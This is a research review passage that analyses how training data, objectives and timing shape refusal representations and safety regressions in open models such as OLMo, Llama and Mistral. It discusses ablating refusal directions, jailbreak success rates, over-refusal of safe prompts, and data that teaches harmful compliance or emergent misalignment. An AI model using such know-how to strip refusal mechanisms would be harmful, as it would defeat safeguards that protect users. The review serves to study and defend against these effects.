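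## Experiments that change the data or the objective and hold the rest fixed

Shire and Kim's two 25-step fine-tuning runs on Mistral 7B started from the same weights and differed only in their training text. The gap in false alarms between them therefore points to the text, or to chance. Stage–data confounding rarely allows this comparison in ordinary post-training. Experiments that vary one factor at a time take four forms:

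| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference between the models suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | starting checkpoint, objective, number of steps | an effect of the data |
| Objective | starting checkpoint, data, number of steps | an effect of the objective |
| When the data appear | total data, objective | an effect of timing or order |
| Random seed | everything else | how much models vary by chance |

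The last comparison is needed to interpret the other three, because a difference between models trained on two datasets means little if two runs on the same dataset differ just as much. However, several of the experiments below trained only one model per condition.

### Moral stories and moral statements

Reblitz-Richardson took the step 1,000 checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, when probes were just beginning to detect moral words, and fine-tuned three copies for 1,000 steps with identical LoRA settings. One copy trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, another on short statements generated from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on Darwin. Moral-word probes then scored 0.740 on the first copy and 0.750 on the other two. The difference is probably a single test sentence, since 71 correct out of 96 gives 0.740 and 72 gives 0.750.

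The models did differ in critical noise, the amount of noise at which a probe fails. The first measurements used five noise levels, and most layers ran into the highest one. Reblitz-Richardson therefore recalculated critical noise exactly, from the distances between the test sentences and the probe's boundary:

| | Statements | Stories and Darwin |
|---|---|---|
| Critical noise | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 |
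| Typical size of an activation's entries | 2.21 | 2.42 and 2.45 |
| Critical noise relative to activation size | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

After the correction for scale, the difference between the story model and the statement model was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. This is weak evidence, because the interval barely excludes zero and covers only the uncertainty in measuring one model per corpus, without the variation between training seeds.

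Activation scale explains less of the gap in noise tolerance than Reblitz-Richardson suggests. Reblitz-Richardson reports that correcting for scale removes about two-thirds of the gap, which falls from 1.34 to 0.44. But 0.44 is in multiples of the activation size, so it would be smaller than 1.34 even if scale explained nothing. In percentages, the statement model tolerated 29% and 37% less noise than the other two models before the correction, and 22% and 27% less after it. By this measure, scale accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap, and the lack of repeated runs is the bigger problem.

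The corpora differ in size and repetitiveness as well as moral content. The stories contain 247,000 tokens, the statements 500,000 and the Darwin text 420,000. If every batch was full, the models were trained on the stories about eight times, the statements four times and the Darwin text five times. The statements are far more repetitive, and the training loss on them fell from 5.5 to 1.0, while the loss on the stories only fell from 4.3 to 4.0. Memorising near-identical sentences may have made the representation fragile, whatever the sentences were about. Fine-tuning on templated facts, such as "Copper is a metal", would test this. The similarity between the Darwin and story models also suggests that moral content mattered little.

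### Varied refusal openings

Labunets changed a much smaller feature of the data, the first word of each refusal. When a model trains to begin its answer with token r, the loss on that token pushes the last layer's activation along

w_r − Σ p(v) w_v

Here w_v is the vector the model uses to score token v as the next token, and p(v) is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same for every example and the updates point in similar directions, whereas varied openings make the updates point in more varied directions.

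To measure the spread, Labunets used stable rank:

stable rank = Σ σᵢ² / σ₁²

As in the effective rank that Lan and colleagues used, the σᵢ are the strengths of a matrix's perpendicular directions, with σ₁ the largest. The value is 1 when every row lies along one direction. For a table that marks the first word of each of 40 refusals, the value is 1 if all the refusals begin with the same word and 4 if four different first words appear ten times each.

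In an experiment that required no training, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings and calculated the push that each pair would exert on the Instruct version of OLMo 2 1B. The stable rank of these pushes rose with the number of openings and was about twice as high at layer 7 as at the last layer. This comparison holds the model and prompts fixed, but it describes only the first step that training would take.

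Labunets made five versions of a dataset that paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals. The refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, depending on the version. Labunets trained a separate copy of the model on each version until it refused at least 60% of the questions. In copies trained with more openings, the activations behind refusal had a higher stable rank, and removing the copy's mean-difference direction stopped fewer refusals.

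Only the refusals differed between these datasets, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data fairly well. However, the copies reached 60% after different numbers of steps. In the two runs that Labunets followed over time, removing the direction had its largest effect within a narrow window of training, so some of the difference may depend on when each copy reached 60%.

A higher stable rank also doesn't necessarily mean more refusal directions. Suppose refusal shifts every prompt's activation along one direction, with a squared length of 9, and differences between prompts add another 3 spread thinly over many directions. The stable rank is about 12/9, or 1.3. If the common shift shrinks to 3, the stable rank rises to 6/3, or 2, although refusal still uses one direction. The weaker effect of removing the direction is better evidence that refusal has spread out. Removing several directions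 at once would show how far it has spread, but Labunets left that attack for later work. The model had also already been through refusal training, so the experiment shows how new refusals reshape an existing mechanism.

### Helpful and harmless data

A direction can miss changes that don't lie along it, so *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) follows the overall shape of the activations. Persistent homology treats the activations for a set of prompts as a cloud of points and links any two points closer than a distance ε. As ε grows, separate clusters merge, and closed loops appear and later fill in. The method records the ε at which each event happens. Comparing the records from neighbouring checkpoints shows how fast the cloud's shape is changing.

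Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on preferred answers from a public dataset of human judgments. They trained one version of each model on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data and one on a mixture. They call these "alignment objectives", but every version used the same supervised fine-tuning loss, so the experiment varies the data rather than the objective.

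The shape changed fastest near the start of training. In the three models with exact reported timings, the rate of change peaked between steps 5 and 20. For 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the change was more concentrated in the first third of training than when the checkpoints were shuffled. All the datasets were related to alignment, though. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as recipes, might produce the same early burst, since a model often changes most when its training data first change.

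The datasets made little difference at this stage. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the first 50 steps in three of the models with three seeds per dataset, giving nine runs per model. They measured how far apart the average trajectories of the three datasets were, then compared the result with other ways of dividing the nine runs into three groups. The p-values were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998, so grouping the runs by dataset separated them no better than an arbitrary grouping.

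Values this close to 1 in all three models mean that most arbitrary groupings separated the runs more than the true grouping did. This would happen if the seed affected the shape more than the data did. Each true group contains one run from each seed, so the seed effects largely cancel in its average, while an arbitrary group can contain two runs with the same seed. Shuffling the dataset labels only among runs that share a seed would be a more sensitive test.

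The paper's claim that the datasets have distinguishable effects mainly concerns the end of training, for which there is one run per dataset. Even then, all three datasets moved the shape in similar directions, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.94. Harmlessness data generally moved it furthest.

The shape of the activations is also hard to connect to safety. The three base models refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout fine-tuning, even though their activations changed. Refusal rose noticeably only in Phi-3-mini, the one model that had already been through instruction training. On one measure, the shape of its activations also changed in the opposite direction from the base models. Malhotra and colleagues attribute this to the instruction training, but with only one such model, it could equally be specific to Phi-3.

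### SFT, reasoning and preferences

Turning to the objective, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways. Ra-SFT is SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe. ORPO is a form of preference training that, like DPO, learns from pairs of responses. According to the paper, the training data were fixed and only the objective varied, but its description of the data contradicts this:

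| Method | Prompts | Responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16,000 from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails | answers and refusals | imitation |
| Ra-SFT | the same | answers and refusals with reasoning written by GPT-4o | imitation |
| ORPO | 11,179 matched from BeaverTails | preferred and rejected pairs | imitation and preference |

SFT and Ra-SFT use the same loss on different data, while SFT and ORPO differ in both loss and data. ORPO's data seem to leave out the ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a much larger share of its examples concerned safety. With batches of 128 and three passes through the data, SFT made about 470 updates and ORPO about 260.

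In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from Ra-SFT. In Gemma, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions was about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell to 0.72 in the late ones. SFT and Ra-SFT share a loss and a set of prompts, yet their directions were further apart than those of SFT and ORPO, which share neither. The content of the responses therefore seems to have mattered more than the loss, which is almost the reverse of the paper's conclusion that the training method shapes refusal beyond the effect of the data.

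The activations were measured at the end of the prompt, which may explain part of the gap. After Ra-SFT, Gemma and Qwen wrote a block of reasoning before every answer, so at that point they were about to start reasoning, while the other versions were about to answer or refuse. Measuring the Ra-SFT models at the end of the reasoning would be a fairer comparison. The measurement position can't explain the whole gap, because Llama often refused direct harmful requests without a reasoning block, and its Ra-SFT direction was still the one least like the others.

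On a set of jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded much less often after ORPO than after SFT: 22% versus 48% of the time against Llama, 3% versus 44% against Gemma, and 19% versus 35% against Qwen. The larger share of safety data in ORPO's training set could account for some of this advantage. Running SFT on the preferred responses from ORPO's pairs, for the same number of updates, would isolate the effect of the objective.

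### One set of safety examples, two objectives

The replay study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado controls the data much better, because the runs with safety examples all used the same 500 and differed only in the loss:

L = L_task + β · L_imitate + α · L_match

L_imitate is the loss for imitating the safe responses, and L_match is the loss for matching the original model's predictions. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions. An extra control used neither safety loss but kept the same batches and number of updates as the replay runs. Its average rate of harmful answers differed from that of ordinary task training by at most 3.3 points, so the batches and number of updates had little effect.

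As described earlier, similarity to the original refusal direction didn't predict how many harmful requests Mistral answered. The same was true of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The last column gives the share of refusals that stopped when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each model's own refusal direction.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Cosine with original direction | Harmful requests answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Refusals stopped by removal |
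|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.000 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 3.5% | 65% |
| Imitating | 0.827 | 1.2% | 24.9% | 6% |
| Matching | 0.995 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 71% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 10.5% | 54% |

The direction rotated furthest in the model that answered the fewest harmful requests. After the first of the three tasks, that model's new direction had already lost its control over refusal, and removing it stopped only 3% of refusals. The safety examples were identical, so the difference between imitating and matching must come from the objective or from chance. Chance is unlikely because, over three seeds with one task order, removing the direction stopped 6% of refusals after imitating and 69% after matching, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 percentage points.

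The contrast is weaker in Mistral, at 20% versus 28%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. The original Mistral direction had a weak effect on refusal, since removing it stopped only 42% of refusals. In a single run of Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 15% and 59%.

Labunets's work suggests one reason for the result in Llama. The supplied refusals come from the WildJailbreak dataset, and Labunets found that its responses begin in many more ways than OLMo 2's own refusals do. Imitating varied openings could spread refusal over several directions, while matching would preserve the original model's narrower range of openings. But the model trained with both losses also imitated the varied refusals, and removing its refusal direction still stopped 54% of refusals. Rewriting the 350 refusals among the safety examples so they all begin the same way would show how much the openings contribute.

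Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also report that the effects of the two losses are not additive. Imitation reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers by 37 points on its own, but by only 3.5 points when matching was already in use. The smaller drop was almost unavoidable, because matching alone had brought the rate down to 4.9%, leaving it little room to fall. Mistral is a better test, since matching alone left its rate at 46.7%. Imitation still lowered Mistral's rate by less when combined with matching, by 40 points instead of 69.

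They made one comparison that changed the data but not the objective. For Mistral trained with both losses, they changed the safety examples from 70% harmful and 30% harmless to an even split. In the two task orders they tried, the refusal rate on difficult safe prompts fell by 11 and 15 percentage points, and the share of harmful prompts the model answered rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points.

### The same data at a different time

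The task-only runs in the replay study also serve as an experiment on timing, because the models learned the same three tasks (code, German summaries and science questions) in all six orders. Llama's final rate of harmful answers ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Repeating one order with three seeds gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, so the order clearly mattered.

Science questions damaged Llama's safety most when the model learned them last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compare the 10.4% of harmful requests that Llama answered after learning science questions first with an average of 47.7% after learning them last, but the second figure includes the damage from the two earlier tasks. During the science task itself, the rate rose by 4.6 points when the task came first, and by 13 and 22 points in the two orders where it came last. The effect of a dataset on safety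 can therefore depend on what the model learned before it, which an experiment from a single starting checkpoint can't show.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests whether safety data work better early or late in pretraining. It trains models of 1.7 billion weights under different schedules. The safety data are harmful web pages that earlier researchers had rewritten, for example by adding context or by turning them into refusals or moral lessons. To compare the schedules, the study trains linear probes on the final layer to separate safe from unsafe web text, as labeled by GPT-4o-mini.

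A probe of this kind might separate the classes well under every schedule, because unsafe web pages differ from safe ones in topic and vocabulary, which a model learns to represent without any safety data. The harmfulness probes in Olmo 3 have the same problem. Pairs of passages on one topic, such as a news report about a poisoning and instructions for one, would be more likely to reveal an effect of the safety data. The final layer may also not be the best place to probe, since moral content in OLMo 2 was most readable in the middle layers.

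Changing when a run introduces safety data can also change the amount, because a run that adds them later and keeps them until the end contains less of them unless the total is fixed. The learning rate is usually lower late in training, so the same text changes the weights less. The data's effect also has less time to fade before the final measurement, and fading can be fast, as Dingeto's experiment with Pythia 160M showed. A schedule with late safety data might therefore look better at the last checkpoint only because the data were recent. Probing each model at the same number of steps after its last safety data, as well as at the end, would separate recency from a lasting benefit of timing.

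### Variation between seeds in pretraining

The seed comparisons so far come from fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same weights, so the directions can be compared directly. Pretraining runs with different seeds start from unrelated random weights, so the same entry of the activation vector can mean something different in each model. The cosine between two such models' harm directions would likely be near zero even if both represented harm equally well. Researchers have to compare quantities that don't depend on the activation axes, such as a refit probe's accuracy or the step at which it first exceeds a threshold, or fit a map that realigns the models' activations before comparing directions, as Dingeto did.

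The PolyPythias are small Pythia models pretrained several times with different seeds. Repeating the OLMo 2 onset measurements on them would show whether moral words always become readable before sentiment, and whether the order of the compositional and syntax probes changes with the seed. Reblitz-Richardson used four splits for the compositional probe, and changing only the probe's data in this way moved its onset by 3,000 steps. Differences between pretraining runs would add to this variation, so a gap of 1,000 steps between two onsets in a single run is too small to establish their order.

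## Tracing a change in Olmo back to its preference data

Comparing the checkpoints from before and after DPO can show that a model refuses less after DPO, but not which training examples caused the change. Olmo 3's DPO dataset contains about 260,000 pairs of responses, any of which could have contributed. Because the Allen Institute published the pairs as well as the checkpoints, researchers can look for the pairs responsible. Some try to predict the pairs' effect before training. Others remove or alter pairs and repeat the training, which is a much better test of cause.

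### How Olmo 3's values rank at each stage

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) studied the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, meaning the considerations that influence its answers to subjective questions. They found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. A longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the method.

The test has 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. For every question, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample answers, seven for each value, ranging from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favour (6). A language model compared Olmo's answer with the samples and placed it on both scales, and the value with the higher position won. A Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rate chess players, then converted the wins and losses into a score s for each value:

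P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

These scores are relative, so a value can fall in the ranking because Olmo came to favour other values more.

The ranking changed most at Instruct SFT and at DPO. It changed less during the earlier round of SFT on reasoning examples, and least during reinforcement learning. Values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma rose at SFT, then fell at DPO. Safety prompts made up a larger share of the DPO data than of the Instruct SFT data, so a shortage of them can't explain the fall.

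Many of these values are hard to separate from refusal. For example, the sample answers that most favour intellectual property rights consistently refuse the request. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* therefore gives each value a refusal score f, the share of its most favourable sample answers that are refusals. If DPO did nothing except make Olmo refuse less, each value's score would change by roughly

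Δs ≈ −k·f

where k depends on how much refusal fell. Dozens of values would seem to change although only one habit had. Sun and colleagues concluded that most of the change at DPO was of this kind.

A second version of the test uses questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with sample answers that contain no refusals. Changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly, so DPO may also have changed some broader form of caution. But Olmo may refuse questions that Claude answers, and counting its refusals on the new questions would show how much of the confound remains.

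### Predicting the change from the pairs

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the changes at DPO from the dataset alone. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activation on the rejected response from its activation on the preferred one. They also computed a direction v for each value from the test's sample answers. The prediction is the average dot product over the n pairs:

predicted change in v = (1/n) Σ (a_preferred − a_rejected) · v

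The rankings of the values by predicted change and by actual change had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Only the order of the predictions is meaningful, because the value directions may share a component that almost any dataset would align with, much as Olmo 3's harm directions all shared an average of Alpaca prompts.

The correlation across 265 values is weaker evidence than that number suggests, because the values did not move independently. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the values moved along one line between refusing and complying, the method may have correctly predicted only that DPO would reduce refusal. The longer account adds predictions for other models and datasets. Most were better than chance, and some were better than refusal scores alone could explain, but it still calls the overall results "somewhat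 inconclusive".

The method worked about as well on 1% of a dataset as on all of it, and *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* takes this as a sign that the relevant signal is spread throughout the data. But 1% of Olmo 3's pairs is about 2,600. A random sample of that size would give a reasonable estimate of the average even if only one pair in 20 carried the signal, so the result doesn't show how concentrated the cause is in the data.

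Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a smaller set of DPO pairs gave better evidence. Training on the swapped pairs raised the values with high refusal scores. The changes were also larger and easier to predict than with the original labels, so the SFT model was easier to push towards safety than away from it.

### Scoring the training pairs of OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire looked for the preference pairs behind one specific behaviour. They compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The SFT model refused certain harmful requests with or without a formatting constraint, such as a word limit. The DPO model also refused the plain requests, but it often complied when the constraint was added. For one request, it complied in 95 of 100 answers with the constraint and in none without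 it.

Their method has four steps.

1. Isolate the behaviour. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers per request from both checkpoints, with and without constraints. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO model gave harmful answers, and only with a constraint.
2. Represent the behaviour as a vector. They ran both models' answers through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the activations over each answer at layer 20, and subtracted. The average difference over the 150 requests is b.
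3. Represent each training pair in the same way. The vector dᵢ is the SFT checkpoint's average activation on the preferred response minus its average activation on the rejected one.
4. Rank all 378,000 pairs by the cosine between dᵢ and b.

A rotation of the activation space during DPO can affect the scores of frozen probes but not these scores, because every activation here comes from the SFT checkpoint.

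In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response refused. Some of those refusals were undesirable, such as one to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. A high or low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a label is wrong.

To check the vector, Xiao and Aranguri added b to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that had a formatting constraint, but hardly more often with plain ones. The vector therefore captures something narrower than a general willingness to comply.

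### Removing the pairs and training again

A ranking alone can't identify a cause because, as *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out, some example always ranks first, whether or not it mattered. Xiao and Aranguri therefore edited the dataset, repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint, and tested the new models on 120 harmful requests with formatting constraints, taken from real conversations.

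| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful answers | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30,000 pairs removed | 63% | no noticeable loss |
| Preferred and rejected exchanged in the top 30,000 | 78% | slight loss |
| All pairs involving four of the 20 source models removed | 84% | no significant loss |

The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset. Xiao and Aranguri also trained models after removing the same number of pairs at random, to control for the smaller dataset. In an appendix, they report that removing or exchanging the pairs made the models refuse safe requests slightly more often.

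The effects of the pairs evidently don't simply add up. If they did, exchanging the labels would have twice the effect of removing the pairs, more than enough to eliminate the behaviour, but it reduced harmful answers by only 78%.

The 84% result is harder to compare with the others. If the 20 source models contributed equally, removing four would remove about 37% of the pairs. Xiao and Aranguri also tried four ways of choosing the models, each giving a different set, and the 84% seems to come from the most successful one.

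They compared their activation-based ranking with two alternatives. One was an LLM judge that rated how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. The other was LESS, a gradient-based method that estimates whether training on a pair would push the weights in the same direction as training on examples of the behaviour. The activation method reduced harmful answers most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better when the smallest number of pairs tested was removed.

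Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building b, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated and graded about 3.2 million answers. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, but the judge needed none, so the judge could be the cheapest for a single investigation.

### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

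Refusal may be an unusually favourable case for this kind of test. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) trained a small adapter on about 25,000 of Olmo 3's SFT examples, starting from the 7B model after midtraining. They looked for the examples responsible for each of seven behaviours, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such wording less often.

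Training only on coding problems brought out most of the behaviours to some degree, with refusal the main exception. When Rosser and Lee added the examples most associated with refusal to the coding data, refusal returned. Together, the removal and addition results make a good case that these examples taught refusal, because they test both whether the examples are needed and whether they are enough.

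Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviours belong to an assistant character the model had already learned in midtraining, so almost any assistant data can bring them out. This would fit the persona selection model. But their adapter was small and was trained on about 1% of the SFT data, so the data might have a different effect in a full training run.

They also tested the attribution methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

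| How the examples were chosen | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge performed best here, so the activation method's advantage in OLMo 2 may not hold for other problems. The gradient method removed more risky examples than activation differences did but left twice as much misalignment. Either some risky examples matter much more than others, or results vary a good deal between retraining runs. Repeating the experiment in each row with several seeds would distinguish between these explanations.

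### Reading a whole preference dataset

Both attribution studies began with known behaviours, whereas Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) asked what Olmo 3's DPO data would teach a model in general. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data and fitted a sparse autoencoder to its activations. They sorted features that tend to be active together into 814 groups, and sorted the DPO pairs into 512 topics according to the features active in either response. They ignored the preference labels when sorting the pairs so that the topics would not already reflect which responses were preferred.

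For each pair and each feature group G, they then computed

u = (1/|G|) Σ (p_g − q_g)

where the sum runs over the features g in the group. The value p_g is 1 if feature g is active on more than 1% of the preferred response's tokens and 0 otherwise, and q_g is the same for the rejected response. They averaged u within each topic and subtracted its average over all other topics. This removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as longer preferred responses activating more features.

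A feature group with a high result should become more active in the model's answers after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and found that the predictions explained about 90% of the variance in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second analysis, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The figure of 0.9 is less surprising given that the test prompts came from the training dataset and DPO is designed to make a model's answers more like the preferred responses than the rejected ones. Prompts from other sources would be a harder test of whether the method can predict how the training generalises.

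The analysis did find a plausible source of the loss of safety. In some groups of pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. According to Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. After DPO, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests than their SFT versions. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that DPO mainly lowered the general tendency to refuse.

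### Whether the old refusal direction still works

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of preventing the loss of safety. Filtering removed the pairs that taught compliance. Reward shaping kept the pairs but changed the reward r to

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. In a third method, they steered the model along its refusal direction while training it on the preferred responses.

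Steering during training worked poorly, and they suspected that it had damaged the refusal direction. To find out, they took the SFT model's refusal vector, added it at increasing strengths α to the models produced by each method, and measured how often they refused. A simple model of such a curve is

log-odds of refusal = c + g·α·cos θ

where c is the model's tendency to refuse without steering, g is its sensitivity to its own refusal direction, and θ is the angle between that direction and the old vector.

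If the old vector has no effect, g may be zero, meaning that the model no longer responds to a refusal direction at that layer. But θ may also be 90 degrees, in which case the direction has rotated and still works fully. Recomputing the vector from the trained model helps to tell these apart, in the same way as refitting a probe:

| What training changed | Effect of the SFT model's vector | Effect of a recomputed vector |
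|---|---|---|
| The direction rotated | weaker or absent | as strong as before |
| Sensitivity to the direction fell | weaker or absent | weaker or absent |
| Only the starting tendency changed | same curve, shifted sideways | same curve, shifted sideways |

The SFT model's vector was less effective in the model trained with steering. A recomputed vector was also less effective, but the drop was smaller. The simplest explanation is that the direction rotated somewhat and the model also became less sensitive to it. But the recomputed vector could also be less effective because it is a poor estimate of the direction, or because refusal came to depend on another layer, as possibly happened in the R2D2 run on Mistral. Testing recomputed vectors at several layers would help rule this out.

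Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model learned to work around the steering. When they instead steered on the rejected responses, so that the vector accounted for the refusals that DPO was discouraging, the direction stayed usable. Steering can therefore lose power after training because of the method used to protect refusal, rather than because of the preference data.

### What the data explain and what the objective might

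Like the controlled fine-tuning experiments, retraining supports a causal claim because only the data change. In OLMo 2, the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs contributed to harmful compliance. The experiment tested them as a group, so it doesn't show that any individual pair mattered. More than a third of the behaviour also remained after retraining. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's own account of Goodfire's work (Ai2, 2026) also attributes only "part of the regression" to pairs that favoured compliance.

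Predicting a change from the preference data, even before training, is weaker evidence of cause than retraining with some of that data removed. The predicted and actual changes can match because both reflect a general tendency to refuse, regardless of which preference pairs produced it. A prediction is most useful for choosing which data to remove in a retraining experiment.

Some of the change may depend on how DPO uses the pairs. Xiao and Aranguri found one group of OLMo 2 training pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal and another in which it complied, but the DPO model complied with test prompts that resembled the refusal group. The pairs favouring compliance may have been more numerous or more influential, or the model may have learned a general tendency to follow instructions that outweighed the examples of refusal.

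*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also reports that DPO on a public harmlessness dataset made Olmo's SFT model less safe, even though the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones. The preferred responses were still much less safe than what the model would have written itself. A similar gap could explain why Olmo 3's Think version mentioned tests less after DPO, since its preferred DPO responses mentioned them less often than its SFT responses did.

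A reader commenting on *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* suspects that safety falls because the preference data uses responses written by other models. One could test this by keeping the prompts and grading rules but sampling both responses in each pair from the SFT checkpoint. A separate experiment could train on the preferred responses alone, with the ordinary SFT loss, to test whether the drop in safety depends on the contrast with rejected responses. If safety fell just as much, the content of the preferred responses would be the more likely cause.

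Reward shaping partly tests the effect of the objective, because Bhalla and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same preference pairs. Of the methods they compared, it most consistently increased refusal of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's improvement in accuracy. The pairs that favour compliance therefore don't determine the outcome by themselves. Repeating the comparison on the persona vectors that DPO weakened could show whether that weakening also depends on the reward.
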